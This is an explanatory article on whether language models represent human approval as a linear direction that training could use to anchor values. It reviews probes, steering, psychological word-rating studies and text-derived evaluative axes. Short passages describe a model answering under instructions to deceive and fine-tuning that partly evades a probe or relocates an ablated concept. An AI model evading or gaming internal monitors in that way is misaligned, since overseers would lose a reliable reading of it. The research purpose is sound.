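# Whether language models represent human approval as a direction that training could use to anchor values

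## What it would mean for a model to have an approval direction

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from a vast body of human writing. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers. Many concepts correspond to fixed directions in the space of those numbers, and the further a sentence lies along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. An approval direction would track whether people approve of what the text describes. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want from them, don't yet know whether language models contain such a direction or whether developers could use it in training.

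An approval direction is attractive because nobody knows how to specify human values by hand. Developers often rely instead on reward models, networks that learn from human comparisons to give each response a score. *Features as Rewards* (2026) explains that a flexible reward model can fit a limited set of comparisons in many different ways, some of which go wrong on new cases. A language model, by contrast, has learned from an enormous amount of praise, blame, complaint and thanks. *Alignment By Default*, an essay on the idea, argues that any model good enough at predicting the world must contain human values somewhere, because people are part of what it predicts. That alone is little help, since a simulation of every molecule in a human body would also contain the person's values without giving anyone a way to pick them out. The hope is that trained networks represent human values in some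 simple form, as they represent the concept "tree", so that developers would only have to point to that representation.

Value anchoring means tying what an AI system pursues to its own learned representation of what people approve of. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, instead use "Value Anchoring" for a prompt that tells a model to answer as a person who holds a given value. Researchers can try the mechanism on a narrower concept without first settling whether models represent human approval as a direction. *Features as Rewards* does this with factual correctness, using a model's internal features as the reward in training.

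### Approval and its near relations

Approval is a person's or group's favourable judgement of an act, thing or outcome. A full description of it includes who approves, of what, by what standard, and on what information. Residents may approve of a bypass because it takes traffic out of the town but disapprove of it because it cuts through a wood. Shopkeepers on the old road may judge it differently, and either group may change its mind after reading a noise survey.

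The essay *Approval directed agents* imagines an agent, Arthur, that chooses each action by predicting how an overseer, Hugh, would rate it from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and took a few hours to consider it. This specifies the approver, the object and the information, but leaves the standard to Hugh, and his standard can change what Arthur does. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives across, since crossing is very probably best. If Hugh's ratings also reflect how bad a collapse would be, Arthur may stay put. The essay also separates reported approval from real approval, because Hugh may rate an action highly when he has misunderstood it. Any direction that researchers fit to people's ratings is therefore, in the first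 instance, a direction for reported approval.

Several other things occur with approval so often that they can be mistaken for it in data. Valence is psychologists' term for how pleasant or unpleasant something is or makes people feel. A patient can approve of a root canal and still find it very unpleasant. Moral judgement applies the standard of right and wrong conduct, but approval can rest on other standards, as when a chess player approves of a sacrifice. Wellbeing is how well someone's life goes. People can admire a man for giving a kidney to a stranger even if the operation leaves him in worse health. Preference ranks options against each other, so a voter can prefer one of two candidates while approving of neither. Agreement is taking a claim to be true, so readers can agree that a famine has begun without approving of it.

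When people rate words on many scales, most of the variation falls along a single good-bad dimension. A measure of any one of these relations will therefore seem to measure the others too, until someone tests it on examples where they differ, such as root canals and kidney donors.

In linguistics, J. R. Martin and P. R. R. White's Appraisal model (2005) sorts expressions of attitude into affect, judgement and appreciation. Su and Hunston (2019), in *Language patterns and ATTITUDE revisited*, explain the classes with examples. Affect is how someone feels (delighted, bored). Judgement assesses people's behaviour and character, including skill as well as morals, so it covers both "good at baking" and "brave". Appreciation concerns the value of things. A teacher can praise a student's essay in any of these ways, by saying that she loved it, by crediting the writer with critical acumen, or by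 calling the argument coherent. All three express approval, so a direction fitted to sentences of only one class could miss the others.

A single word is often not enough to identify the kind of evaluation, either. Su and Hunston point out that "guilty of" a crime is a judgement while "guilty about" something is a feeling. They also distinguish performing an evaluation from reporting one. A sentence about an old Frenchman who was delighted with his tobacco and soap reports his favourable attitude, which the writer may not share. A direction that responds to the delight regardless of who feels it omits the approver from the approval relation.

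People find these distinctions hard to apply. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks. Pairs of students reached moderate agreement in some subject areas on whether a sentence was evaluative at all. Agreement on the three classes was much lower, between −0.04 and 0.54 depending on class and subject, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One student labelled "it's been a weird 100 years" as appreciation, another as judgement. The students were not native English speakers and could not discuss their disagreements, so better annotators would presumably do better. Still, labels for this subject are noisy, which limits how good a probe trained on them can be.

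### Finding and changing a direction

An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at a given layer for a given input. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, where most experiments on directions take their activations. A direction is a fixed vector in the same space. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the assumption behind the use of directions, called the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that the strength of a concept in an activation is roughly the activation's projection on the concept's direction, and that adding the direction to the activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts lie along curves or spread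 over several subspaces, and one direction would capture those badly.

The projection of an activation *h* onto a direction *v* of length 1 is a single score, *h·v*, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Cosine similarity is the same calculation applied to two directions after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

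Researchers find directions in several ways. A principal component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most (or varies most once earlier components are removed). Finding it requires no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what it tracks. With labelled examples, the simplest method is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive examples. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a label or a rating, and its weights serve as the direction.

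Researchers can use a direction *v* to change a model's activations. Steering adds a multiple of *v* to the activations, *h* + α*v*, to see how the output changes. Ablation removes the concept by subtracting the activation's projection onto *v*, *h* − (*h·v*)*v*, which leaves a score of zero.

This toy example shows the arithmetic with three numbers per activation, although real activations have thousands. It uses two acts that people approve of, two that they disapprove of, and one new item.

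| Item | Group | Activation | Score on the approval direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a lost wallet | approved | (3, 1, 2) | 3.33 |
| Comforting a child | approved | (1, 3, 2) | 3.33 |
| Stealing a bicycle | disapproved | (1, −1, 1) | 0.33 |
| Mocking a stranger | disapproved | (−1, 1, 1) | 0.33 |
| A hot bath | new | (3, 0, 3) | 3.00 |

The approved acts average (2, 2, 2) and the disapproved acts average (0, 0, 1). The difference is (2, 2, 1), whose length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, and dividing by 3 gives the direction *v* = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The bath scores 3 × 2/3 + 0 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 3.00. This is above 1.83, the halfway point between the two groups, so a classifier built on this direction labels the bath "approved".

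Steering the activation for the stolen bicycle, (1, −1, 1), by adding 3*v* gives (3, 1, 2), the activation for returning a wallet. Ablating *v* from the activation for the bath leaves (1, −2, 2), which scores zero.

The bath's high score is a mistake, since nobody has passed judgement on the bath. It scores well because it is pleasant, and the approved acts in the sample happened to be pleasant too.

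### Four conditions on a usable direction

To anchor a model's values, an approval direction would have to be present, separable, robust, and stable when optimized. Each condition requires a different kind of evidence.

A model has an approval direction if scores along that direction predict what people approve of on items that were not used to find it. High accuracy alone is weak evidence, because a probe can memorize which words go with which label. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use a standard correction in which they train a second probe on the same inputs, with labels assigned to word types at random, and subtract its score from the real probe's. The difference, called selectivity, is the part of the score that memorizing cannot explain. The labels must also come from people. *How Language Models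 Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) sorts its examples by the model's own predicted labels, which suits a study of what the model classifies as valid. Doing the same here would produce a direction for what the model labels as approved, and a study would still have to show that this matches human approval.

Even if a probe can decode a concept from a model's activations, the model may not use it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the model's activations down into 16,384 smaller features. They then removed chosen features while the model, under instructions to deceive, answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. When they removed features that the probe weighted heavily and the model's answer was also sensitive to, 13 to 27 percent of answers flipped, depending on how many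 features they removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The gap narrowed on held-out statements, to 12 percent against 8.5. It is also risky to conclude that a model does not use a concept because ablating it leaves behaviour unchanged. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may hold a second copy of the information.

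Whether the model needs to act on its concept of approval depends on how the developer plans to use that concept. A developer who wants a score to train against needs a reliable reading of approval, whether or not the model relies on the concept. A developer who wants the model to act on its own concept of approval needs that concept to drive behaviour, which even a well-formed concept may not do. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that a system can know what such concepts mean without being motivated by them.

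Approval is separable if one can read and move it without reading or moving closely related properties. In the toy case, suppose that pleasant words minus unpleasant words give the direction *p* = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Its cosine similarity with *v* is 0.89, so the two directions largely overlap. Subtracting from *v* its part along *p*, and rescaling to length 1, leaves a direction on which the approved acts average 0.81, the disapproved ones −0.57 and the bath −1.21. So *v* contained something besides pleasantness, and with pleasantness removed the bath no longer scores as approved. In a real model, the remainder might not separate approved acts from disapproved ones, in which case the supposed approval direction was only a pleasantness direction. One result gives reason to doubt that approval is separable. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large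 Language Models*, derived an axis from one model's verdicts on value statements, and its scores correlated at 0.995 with those of an axis for true and false statements about alphabetical order. The best evidence for separability would come from cases where approval differs from truth or pleasantness, together with steering that changes predicted approval without changing answers about either.

An approval direction is robust if it gives the same reading when the wording, topic, language or approver changes, and when someone has written the text to fool the probe. The natural test is to fit the direction on one set of materials and apply it unchanged to another. Steering needs a separate check because Barez and colleagues call it brittle, meaning that a direction found for one task, model or kind of text may not work for another. The approver is probably the hardest thing to vary. A direction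 fitted to one group's ratings might track that group's taste or the most common opinion in the training text, and either would look like approval in general until someone tested it on people who disagree.

The last condition is stability, meaning the direction must still track approval after training on it. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so a measure that was accurate beforehand can stop tracking the goal, which is called over-optimization. Good evidence of stability would be that people who cannot see the scores approve of more outputs as the scores rise, and that the original direction still predicts their judgements after training. Success with a newly trained probe is weaker evidence. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), new probes recovered high accuracy after training, although some of that training had partly evaded the original probe. The concept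 could still be decoded, but the original probe had become less reliable in those cases. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a related failure in which researchers removed a concept along a single direction, but training moved it elsewhere in the representation and the model kept using it.

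## Evaluation in human ratings of word meaning

Psychologists found a good-bad dimension in people's ratings of words decades before anyone looked for one in a neural network. Their studies are a major reason to expect such a direction in a model trained on human text, and researchers can use the published ratings as labels for probes. A probe can't be more specific than its labels, so it matters what the raters judged.

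### The semantic differential

In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum developed the semantic differential, a method for measuring what a word means to a person. A rater usually sees a concept, such as LADY, above a list of seven-point scales with opposite adjectives at each end, such as "fair" and "unfair". From the outside in, the positions on each side mean that the concept is very closely, quite closely, or only slightly related to the nearer adjective. The middle position means that the concept is neutral or that the adjectives don't apply. Raters had to work fast and judge each concept by what it meant to them.

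To find adjectives that people use, the researchers read 40 nouns aloud to about 200 students, who wrote down the first adjective that came to mind for each. "Good" and "bad" came up more than twice as often as any other adjective, and nearly half of the 50 most frequent adjectives were evaluative. The researchers paired the common adjectives with their opposites and added a few sensory pairs to make 50 scales. A hundred students then rated 20 concepts, including SIN, BABY, TORNADO and AMERICA, on every scale.

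The researchers then checked, for every pair of scales, whether high ratings on one went with high ratings on the other, using the 2,000 ratings on each scale (100 students times 20 concepts). Kind–cruel and pleasant–unpleasant, for instance, correlated strongly. They then used factor analysis to summarize the correlations with a few underlying variables, called factors. A scale's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the scale's variance that the factor accounts for. Brave–cowardly had loadings of 0.66, 0.44 and 0.12 on the three main factors, which therefore account for 44, 19 and 1 percent of the variance in ratings of bravery and leave about a third unexplained.

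| Factor | Scales with high loadings | Share of all variance | Share of the variance that the factors capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | good–bad, nice–awful, beautiful–ugly | 33.8% | 68.6% |
| Potency | large–small, strong–weak, heavy–light | 7.6% | 15.5% |
| Activity | fast–slow, active–passive, sharp–dull | 6.2% | 12.7% |

Evaluation is by far the largest factor, accounting for a third of the total variance and more than two thirds of the variance that the factors explain together. Potency is a separate dimension because a HERO and a PACIFIST can both be good while one is strong and the other weak. About half of the total variance fits none of the factors and is a mix of noise and meaning that the three dimensions leave out.

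The size of the evaluation factor depends partly on the choice of scales. A factor's share of all variance is the average of its squared loadings over the scales, so a study with many near-synonyms of "good" and "bad" will produce a large evaluation factor. Osgood and colleagues recognized this problem, so in a later study they took 289 pairs of opposites from Roget's Thesaurus and removed near-synonyms until 76 pairs were left. Evaluation was still the largest factor, but its share of the captured variance fell to 38 percent, with eight factors instead of four.

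In another check, forty students compared adjectives without any concepts to rate. They saw two pairs at a time and chose, for example, whether "relaxed" or "tense" goes better with "sharp". The evaluation dimension from these choices correlated at 0.97 with the original evaluation factor. The corresponding correlations were 0.68 for activity and 0.45 for potency, so evaluation was the most reproducible factor as well as the largest. Osgood, William May and Murray Miron later extended the method to other languages and reported the same three factors in *Cross-Cultural Universals of Affective Meaning* (1975).

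### Several kinds of goodness in one factor

The good–bad factor is large and stable, but this doesn't establish that it measures approval. In the first study, honest–dishonest loaded on evaluation at 0.85, fair–unfair at 0.83 and kind–cruel at 0.82. Fragrant–foul loaded at 0.84, sweet–sour at 0.83 and pleasant–unpleasant at 0.82. Because these loadings are so similar, a high score could mean that people think well of something or merely that they find it pleasant.

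Osgood and colleagues used the evaluative scales' loadings on other factors to distinguish kinds of evaluation: "meek goodness" (kind, altruistic), "dynamic goodness" (successful, important), "dependable goodness" (true, reputable, wise) and "hedonistic goodness" (pleasurable, beautiful). They then ran a factor analysis on the 34 most evaluative scales alone. All 34 loaded positively on a general factor, from 0.78 for good–bad down to 0.36 for intentional–unintentional, but there were also further factors, one of which grouped "successful" and "meaningful" with "cruel" and "dirty". They give the example of an infantryman who saves his own life by cruel means. His action is good by the standard of success and bad by a moral standard, and a single evaluation score would not separate the two.

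The standard also changes with the subject matter. When Navy sonar operators rated recorded sonar signals, "good" went with low, deep, rumbling sounds, although "high" goes with "good" when people rate social concepts. When non-artists rated representational paintings, "good" went with "clear", "ordered" and "controlled". The evaluation factor leaves out the standard in the approval relation described in the previous section, and raters fill it in from the context.

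The factors can merge. In a study of the 1952 American presidential election and another of political concepts relating to the Far East, potency and activity collapsed into one factor, which Osgood and colleagues called dynamism, so that political figures and policies rated as strong were also rated as active. In one psychiatric patient's ratings, "good", "strong" and "active" came close to forming a single dimension. The researchers hypothesized that the more emotion a set of concepts carries, the more the dimensions collapse into one. One patient is weak evidence for a full merger, but the general data showed a milder version, since good things also tended to be strong and active. If the hypothesis is right, evaluation is hardest to separate from other dimensions on charged topics, where a developer would most want to know what people approve of.

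The halo effect, in which a rater who likes something marks it favourably on every scale, could also inflate the evaluation factor for reasons unrelated to meaning. The first study guarded against this by switching concept after every judgement. A later study compared this layout with the usual one, which puts a single concept on each page, and found differences on only 3 of 80 concept-scale pairs, about as many as expected by chance. This rules out a large effect of layout, but the comparison would have missed a halo effect strong enough to survive constant switching.

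### Affective norms

*Ousiometrics* (Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the psychologists Albert Mehrabian and James Russell adapted the three factors to the study of emotion in the 1970s. Evaluation became pleasure, later renamed valence, while activity became arousal and potency became dominance. Osgood's students had placed a thing between "fair" and "unfair", but raters in later studies usually score words directly on the three dimensions, and researchers publish the averages as affective norms.

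The first widely used set was the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), which Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang published in 1999. Undergraduates rated 1,034 words on all three dimensions using the Self-Assessment Manikin, a row of cartoon figures that, for valence, runs from a smile to a frown. The instructions described one end of the valence scale as feeling "happy, pleased, satisfied, contented, hopeful" and the other as feeling unhappy, annoyed, unsatisfied, melancholic, despaired or bored. As Dodds and colleagues point out, boredom is also a state of low arousal, so this wording mixes two of the dimensions.

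In *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) extended the ratings to most well-known English content words. They recruited raters in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept data from 1,827 of them. Each rater scored about 350 words on a single dimension, and most words received between 18 and 30 ratings per dimension. The task was to rate "how you felt while reading each word" from 1 to 9, working quickly and giving a first reaction.

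To test reliability, researchers randomly split each word's raters into two halves, average each half's ratings, and correlate the averages across words. Warriner and colleagues found correlations of 0.914 for valence, 0.689 for arousal and 0.770 for dominance. Valence also agreed best with earlier norms. It correlated at 0.95 with ANEW and at between 0.85 and 0.96 with norms for Dutch, Spanish, Portuguese and Finnish words, while arousal reached only 0.58 to 0.69 in the three of those languages with arousal norms. This is good evidence that the pleasantness of words is much the same across several European languages.

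The largest set, from the National Research Council Canada (NRC), is *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025). It contains valence, arousal and dominance scores for 55,001 English words and phrases, with about eight raters per term on each dimension. For valence, raters chose which of seven answers, from "very positive feelings" to "very negative feelings", the term is often associated with. The instructions told them to choose the answer "that most English speakers will agree with" and defined positive feelings as a broad category that includes pleasure, goodness, happiness, superiority and health. The split-half reliabilities are 0.99 for valence, 0.98 for arousal and 0.96 for dominance.

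An earlier version of the NRC lexicon, from 2018, covers about 20,000 terms. Its raters saw four terms at a time and picked the highest and the lowest on one dimension, a method called best-worst scaling. Dodds and colleagues calculated correlations between the dimensions in that version, and these differ from those of Warriner and colleagues.

| Pair of dimensions | Warriner and colleagues | NRC lexicon, 2018 version |
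|---|---|---|
| Valence and arousal | −0.19 | −0.27 |
| Arousal and dominance | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| Valence and dominance | 0.72 | 0.49 |

If the three dimensions were independent, all of these numbers would be near zero. A correlation of 0.72 means that valence and dominance share about half their variance, and Warriner and colleagues doubted that the two are separate. Mohammad suspected that their raters had not properly understood the difference. Valence and arousal also have a U-shaped relation that the linear correlation does not capture, since very positive and very negative words are both more arousing than neutral ones.

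The correlation between arousal and dominance even changes sign between the two datasets, probably because they asked about dominance differently. Warriner and colleagues had people report whether a word made them feel controlled or in control, and "earthquake", which is exciting but makes people feel powerless, scored 2.14 out of 9. The NRC raters compared how dominant or powerful the terms themselves were, so a menacing word such as "dictator" could score high.

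### Feeling, consensus and approval

None of these instructions is about approval. A reader can approve of surgery and still shudder at the word, as with the root canal in the previous section. Someone who believes revenge is wrong can still find it satisfying to imagine. "Discipline" may remind one person of a harsh teacher and another of an athlete's training, and the first can still approve of strict schools. For each word, a rater who honestly reports a feeling may give the opposite answer to one who reports a judgement.

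Published valence scores don't separate approval from pleasantness. Among the lowest that Warriner and colleagues collected are "leukemia" at 1.47 and "murder" at 1.48. People condemn murderers and pity leukemia patients, but the two words' scores differ by only 0.01 on a nine-point scale. At the top, "sunshine" scores 8.14 and "relaxing" 8.19, both pleasures like the hot bath in the toy example. Among occupations, "dentist" and "lawyer" fall below the median for all words, although many people who dread the dentist are glad that dentists exist. "Firefighter" is rated positive and "police officer" negative. This contrast might reflect disapproval of the police or just the unease of being stopped by an officer, and a valence score can't show which.

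Under the NRC instruction, raters choose what most English speakers would say, so they are predicting an opinion they may not share. Mohammad did this partly to limit the influence of raters' own biases, and describes the scores as common perceptions, without claiming they are correct. The instruction probably also helps explain why reliability was 0.99 with about eight raters per term, but 0.91 with about 20 when raters reported their personal feelings. People can often guess the conventional view of a word even if they disagree about the thing it names. These scores might suit a developer who wants the majority's associations, but they are a poor guide to what any particular group approves of.

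Average ratings can be highly reliable even when raters disagree deeply. Suppose half of a large pool of raters give "hunting" an 8 and the other half give it a 2. The average is 5, and a second large pool would produce about the same average. A word that everybody rates 5 would also average 5, and only the spread of the ratings would distinguish the two words. The standard deviation would be 3 for "hunting" and 0 for the other word. Warriner and colleagues publish the spread for every word, and it is unusually wide for swear words, taboo words and sexual terms. Researchers who train a probe on the averages alone leave this information out.

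Some of this disagreement is between groups. Men's and women's average valence scores correlated at 0.79, those of older and younger raters at 0.82, and those of more and less educated raters at 0.83. Men gave higher valence than women did to the category of weapons and to most taboo words and sexual terms. Warriner and colleagues nonetheless consider the group differences small, because in most comparisons fewer than 100 words passed a significance test at the 1 percent level. This is weak evidence, since about 139 of the 13,915 words would pass by chance, so with so few raters per word the test could detect hardly any real differences. The background questions covered age, sex, education, language and place of upbringing, but not politics or religion, where approval seems likely to differ more.

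Quality checks also push the norms towards consensus. Warriner and colleagues reversed the answers of raters who correlated negatively with the average, assuming they had misread the scale, and dropped those who still correlated with it at below 0.10. Mohammad mixed in questions with predetermined answers and discarded everyone who got more than a fifth of them wrong. Most people these checks catch are careless, and someone who rates "jail" as happy has very likely confused the ends of the scale. But the checks can't distinguish carelessness from sincere but very unusual values. The remaining NRC raters were also a narrow group, since about 95 percent lived in the United States.

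Osgood's original method comes somewhat closer to measuring approval than the norms do. Raters judged the thing itself, from their own point of view, on scales that included fairness and honesty. To get approval labels, researchers could keep those scales apart instead of merging them into one factor, and report each group's ratings separately.

### Power, danger and structure as rival axes

In a paper first circulated in 2021 and published in *Science Advances* in May 2026, Dodds and colleagues question whether good–bad is a basic axis. They argue that the essential meaning of words is better described by the dimensions weak–powerful, safe–dangerous and structured–unstructured. On their account, good–bad runs diagonally across the first two, from powerful and safe to weak and dangerous.

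They start from the valence, arousal and dominance scores of the 2018 NRC lexicon. Because these scores correlate with one another, the researchers apply singular value decomposition, which finds the principal components of the data. The first component accounts for 55.6 percent of the variance, and they interpret it as goodness. The second, at 35.3 percent, is aggression (words such as "conquer" against words such as "siesta"), and the third, at 9.1 percent, is structure. Goodness is mostly valence with some dominance mixed in:

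goodness ≈ 0.86 × valence − 0.15 × arousal + 0.48 × dominance

The researchers then turn the first two axes by 45 degrees:

power = (goodness + aggression) / √2

danger = (aggression − goodness) / √2

Solving these for goodness gives (power − danger) / √2, which is the diagonal. "Success" has a power score of 0.76 and a danger score of −0.05, so its goodness is 0.81 / √2, or 0.57. "Murderer" scores 0.08 on power and 0.68 on danger, so its goodness is −0.42. The two words have almost the same aggression, 0.50 and 0.54, and differ mainly in goodness. Either pair of axes can express this, because rotating the axes doesn't move the words or lose any information.

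A University of Vermont press release reports that the new framework explains over 90 percent of the variance in meaning, compared with roughly 72 percent for valence, arousal and dominance. The comparison is misleading because both figures cover only two of three axes. Either full set of three explains all the variance, since the data consist of only three ratings per word. The first two principal components, goodness and aggression, also explain 90.9 percent before rotation. The figure is therefore a reason to drop the old three axes, but not a reason to prefer power and danger to goodness.

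The argument for the rotation is based on how people use words. Dodds and colleagues weighted each word by its frequency in seven bodies of text, including English fiction, *The New York Times*, Wikipedia, talk radio and Twitter. In all seven, common words lean clearly towards the safe side, while power is spread fairly evenly around its midpoint or slightly above it. Earlier research had found that people favour positive words, which Dodds and colleagues treat as a by-product of favouring safe ones.

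A defender of the older account has several replies. The study uses no new ratings and has only three numbers per word, whereas Osgood's studies derived evaluation from 50 or 76 separate scales. Within those three numbers, the direction of greatest variance is still goodness. The rotation also brings back some of the correlation the researchers objected to in the old dimensions. Power and danger each account for 45.5 percent of the variance (the mean of 55.6 and 35.3) and correlate at (35.3 − 55.6) / (35.3 + 55.6) = −0.22. Finally, the fact that people mostly write about safe things shows which words they need often, but it doesn't show that safety is the more basic distinction in how they understand words.

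Dodds and colleagues have better evidence from a separate project in which people rated 2,000 fictional characters on 464 pairs of opposite traits. Without any rotation by the researchers, the first dimension runs from fools to heroes (lazy–diligent, incompetent–competent) and the second from angels to demons (kind–cruel, humble–arrogant). Villainous–heroic falls on the diagonal between them. The project started from many scales, as Osgood's work did, but good–bad isn't the first dimension. The result covers only characters, though, and the dimensions of the semantic differential also shifted when raters judged a single kind of thing. Social psychologists have found a similar pair of dimensions, communion and agency, in ratings of real people.

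Osgood's figures are compatible with both descriptions. His first 50 scales did not include safe–dangerous. The nearest was ferocious–peaceful, on which "ferocious" loaded 0.69 towards the bad end of evaluation and 0.41 on activity. Dodds and colleagues define danger as a similar mixture, with low valence and high arousal in nearly equal parts in their data.

The challenge therefore only slightly weakens the claim that human ratings contain a strong good-bad direction, but it casts more doubt on the idea that this direction measures one simple thing. If goodness is power minus danger, something with power 0.6 and danger 0.2 gets the same goodness score as something with power 0 and danger −0.4. The first might be a ruthless but brilliant surgeon and the second a quiet afternoon. To approve of the surgeon, people have to weigh brilliance against ruthlessness, a judgement they don't have to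 make about the afternoon.

Dodds and colleagues recommend that each new study start with 20 to 50 simple pairs of opposites and derive its own axes. If approve–disapprove were one of those pairs, its loadings would show whether approval follows the good-bad diagonal or lies closer to power or to safety.

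## How an evaluative axis arises from text alone

If a network learns only from text, any evaluation dimension it has must come from how people use words. Researchers first looked for one in word vectors, also called static embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Word vectors are simpler than a language model's activations, which change with context.

### Why neighbouring words share an evaluation

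Someone who praises a hotel usually uses several favourable words, so "clean", "friendly" and "lovely" turn up in the same reviews. Conjunctions give a further clue, because "and" tends to join adjectives with the same evaluation and "but" tends to join opposites. A writer might call a tax proposal "simple and well received" or "simplistic but well received". *Measuring Praise and Criticism* (Turney and Littman, 2003) describes a 1997 program by Vasileios Hatzivassiloglou and Kathleen McKeown that used this pattern to split adjectives into two groups. The program labelled the more frequent group positive, since people use positive adjectives more often. It was right for 78 to 92 percent of adjectives, and did best on those that appeared in many conjunctions. The clue probably works less well for nouns, since people also use "and" to join opposites such as "love and death".

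Turney and Littman used a broader clue that works for any kind of word. They chose seven praising words (good, nice, excellent, positive, fortunate, correct, superior) and their opposites (bad, nasty, poor, negative, unfortunate, wrong, inferior), and measured how strongly other words are associated with each set. Their measure of association was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

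PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ p(a near b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

PMI is 0 if the words meet as often as chance predicts, 1 if they meet twice as often and −1 if they meet half as often. A word's score is its total PMI with the praising words minus its total PMI with the damning words:

score(word) = Σ PMI(word, praising word) − Σ PMI(word, damning word)

Suppose "honest" occurs near "good" four times as often as chance predicts, and near "bad" half as often as chance predicts. In base-2 logarithms, the good/bad pair then adds 2 − (−1) = 3 to the score for "honest".

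Turney and Littman took their counts from AltaVista, a search engine that covered roughly 100 billion words of English and could find pages where two words appeared within ten words of each other. They tested the scores on 3,596 words from a lexicon that labels words positive or negative. The sign of the score matched the label for 82.8 percent of the words, and for 95.5 percent of the half with the strongest scores. The method needed a lot of text to work well, with accuracy falling to 76 percent with two billion words and 61 percent with ten million. Always guessing "negative" would have scored 55 percent.

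Accuracy also depends on the choice of seed words. It dropped sharply when Turney and Littman replaced the original fourteen with words that had the same labels and similar frequencies, such as "classic" and "super" for praise and "pick" and "capital" for criticism. They describe the original words as defining what the score measures. By that definition, it measures a mixture of qualities, since "correct" concerns truth or propriety, "fortunate" concerns luck, and "nice" is mostly about pleasantness. Like Osgood's evaluation factor, the score doesn't specify the standard of judgement. A single score per word also ignores what the word is describing. Turney and Littman point out that "unpredictable" is a complaint about a car's steering but can be a compliment to a film's plot.

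### Antonyms in similar contexts

Later methods, such as word2vec and GloVe, learn vectors from the contexts in which words occur, so words with similar contexts end up with similar vectors. This makes opposites hard to tell apart, because they often share contexts. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) gives the example of "happy" and "sad", which both occur with words such as "person", "feeling" and "day". *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) explains that this happens because a writer can usually replace a word with its antonym and still have a normal sentence. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) reports that GloVe gives "cheaper" and "inexpensive" vectors similar to that of "expensive". "Good" and "bad" should be close for the same reason, since people apply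 both to weather, ideas and dogs.

An invented example shows why an evaluative direction can exist anyway. Each number below is a word's PMI with one context word.

| Word | "meal" | "forecast" | "enjoyed" | "complained" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| disgusting | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| sunny | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| dreary | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The cosine similarity of "delicious" and "disgusting" is 0.43, while that of "delicious" and "sunny" is −0.29, so cosine similarity groups these words by topic rather than by evaluation. But "delicious" minus "disgusting" is (0, 0, 2, −2), and so is "sunny" minus "dreary". Subtraction cancels the topic each pair shares and leaves the difference in evaluation. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) describes real token vectors similarly, with "hot" and "cold" in the same domain, temperature, but at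 opposite ends of a polarity axis within it.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a theory of why such differences line up. They treat a word as a bundle of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal, and assume that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. The PMI of two words is then a sum with one term per attribute:

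PMI(i, j) = f₁(i, j) + f₂(i, j) + … + f_d(i, j)

Each attribute's term depends only on whether words *i* and *j* have that attribute. If two words differ in only one attribute, subtracting one word's PMI values from the other's cancels the terms for all other attributes, and the remainder is the same for every pair that differs only in that attribute. The more strongly an attribute affects which words occur together, the more the vectors vary along its direction. This would explain a large evaluation dimension if people's likes and dislikes strongly affect their choice of words.

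The theory also applies to networks that learn by prediction, such as word2vec, which learns to predict a word's neighbours. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec would exactly reproduce the table of PMI values if its vectors had enough dimensions, as *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) recounts. So word2vec draws on the same statistic that Turney and Littman computed from search results.

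Korchinski and colleagues tested their theory on Wikipedia text using analogies such as countries and nationalities, but did not test good against bad. Their assumption that attributes are independent is also doubtful for evaluation. A kind act is usually a good one, so "kind" and "good" are unlikely to be separate attributes with separate effects on the surrounding words.

### Agreement with ratings across languages and centuries

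Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020), in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, tested how well word vectors reproduce human ratings of pleasantness. Their method, ValNorm, resembles Turney and Littman's but compares vectors instead of counting pages. It uses 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words that psychologists had chosen because people rate them consistently:

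score(w) = [mean cosine with pleasant words − mean cosine with unpleasant words] / standard deviation of all 50 cosines

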